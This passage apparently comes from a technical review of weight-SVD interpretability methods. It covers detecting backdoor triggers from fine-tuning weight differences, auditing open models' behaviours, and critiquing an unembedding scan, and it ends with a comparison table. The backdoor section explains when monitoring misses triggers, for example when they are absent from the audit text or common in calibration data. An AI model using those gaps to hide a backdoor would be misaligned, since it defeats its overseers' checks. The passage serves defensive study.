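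In one backdoored model, a principal component analysis of the activations separated triggered prompts from the rest when the sample contained 313 of them, but not when it contained 10. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly. This is a real-model case of the rare trigger in the two-axis example. The weight-based method was less consistent on models trained to forget a topic, flagging between 36 and 95 per cent of conversations about that topic.

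Zhong and Raghunathan also used the directions to audit OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran a million conversations through each model, and a language model summarised the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. Qwen had 26 directions related to emoji, while the others had one or two. On 50 prompts where emoji would be appropriate, Qwen used them in 50 per cent of its replies, OLMo in 26 per cent and Llama in 6 per cent. The counts correctly predicted that Qwen would use emoji most, but they don't explain why OLMo used them far more than Llama. Political content made up roughly 2 to 4 per cent of the examples sampled from OLMo's public fine-tuning data, but none of the model's directions related to it.

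An audit of this kind still needs data, because the labels come from conversations, and it can reveal a backdoor only if some of those conversations contain the trigger. Monitoring, by contrast, needs the trigger to be rare or absent in the calibration conversations, since a common trigger becomes part of the normal range. The method also depends on having the original model. When applied to the fine-tuned weights directly, it detected backdoors perfectly in some models and hardly better than chance in others.

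### Scanning the unembedding of three open models

*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) goes further and uses no text. It takes the SVD of the unembedding matrix in GPT-OSS-120B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B, and lists the top 20 tokens for each of the first 30 directions. This takes minutes on one GPU.

GPT-OSS's first direction consists of punctuation and common words, like the first directions in GPT-2. Its later directions include software terms, numbers, Chinese characters and words from formal specifications, such as "VALID" and "REQUIRED". Gemma's most coherent directions contain English words spelled with the long s found in old printed books. Several of Qwen's directions consist largely of Korean characters, and others contain words that Miyashita considered too offensive to print.

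The lists are interesting, but Miyashita concludes too much from them. The claim that they show what a model is most likely to say is wrong, because the unembedding doesn't show how often the final residual stream points in each direction. The SVD misjudged the two-axis layer for the same reason. Miyashita's inference that old books had a dominant influence on Gemma's training is also uncertain, because tokens that hardly ever occur in training end up with similar rows too. The cluster could equally mean that its words were rare.

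Miyashita reports that after instruction tuning, some directions in Qwen changed from brackets to words in several languages. But the published code reads only one end of each direction, so an arbitrary sign flip could produce the same change.

The offensive words appear in both versions of Qwen, so Miyashita concludes that instruction tuning doesn't remove such problems. However, a model can learn to avoid a word without changing that word's row in the unembedding matrix. Gemma's unembedding matrix was almost identical before and after instruction tuning, so this matrix may show very little about what the tuning did.

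Miyashita also proposes finding glitch tokens by giving each token $t$ the score $\sum_k \sigma_k |U_{tk}|$, where $U_{tk}$ is the token's entry in the $k$-th singular vector over the vocabulary. Since $\sigma_k U_{tk}$ is a coordinate of the token's row, a low score mostly means the row is short, which one can measure without an SVD. The score flagged 9,819 tokens in GPT-OSS, including a well-known Chinese glitch token but also many unused entries. Miyashita hasn't yet tested it against labelled lists of glitch tokens.

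The table compares the main options for someone choosing a method:

| Method | Inputs needed | Cost | Coverage | Known failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVD of weights | Weights | Minutes for a large matrix | All linear directions, up to the rank | Ignores how often a direction is in use; mixes features in superposition |
| Data-weighted SVD | Weights and sample text | One run over the text, plus an SVD | Directions with the most output variance | Misses rare inputs; partly describes the text |
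| ROTATE | Weights; text for descriptions | 4 to 7 GPU-hours per layer, as reported | Parts of neurons that match the vocabulary | Misses position and other functions without words |
| SVD of a fine-tuning difference | Both models' weights; text for labels and normal ranges | One SVD per matrix, plus monitoring | The largest changes from fine-tuning | Needs the original model; an audit misses triggers absent from its text |
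| Sparse autoencoder | Activations on a large body of text | Training for each layer | Features common in that text | Misses rare features; may learn structure the model doesn't use |
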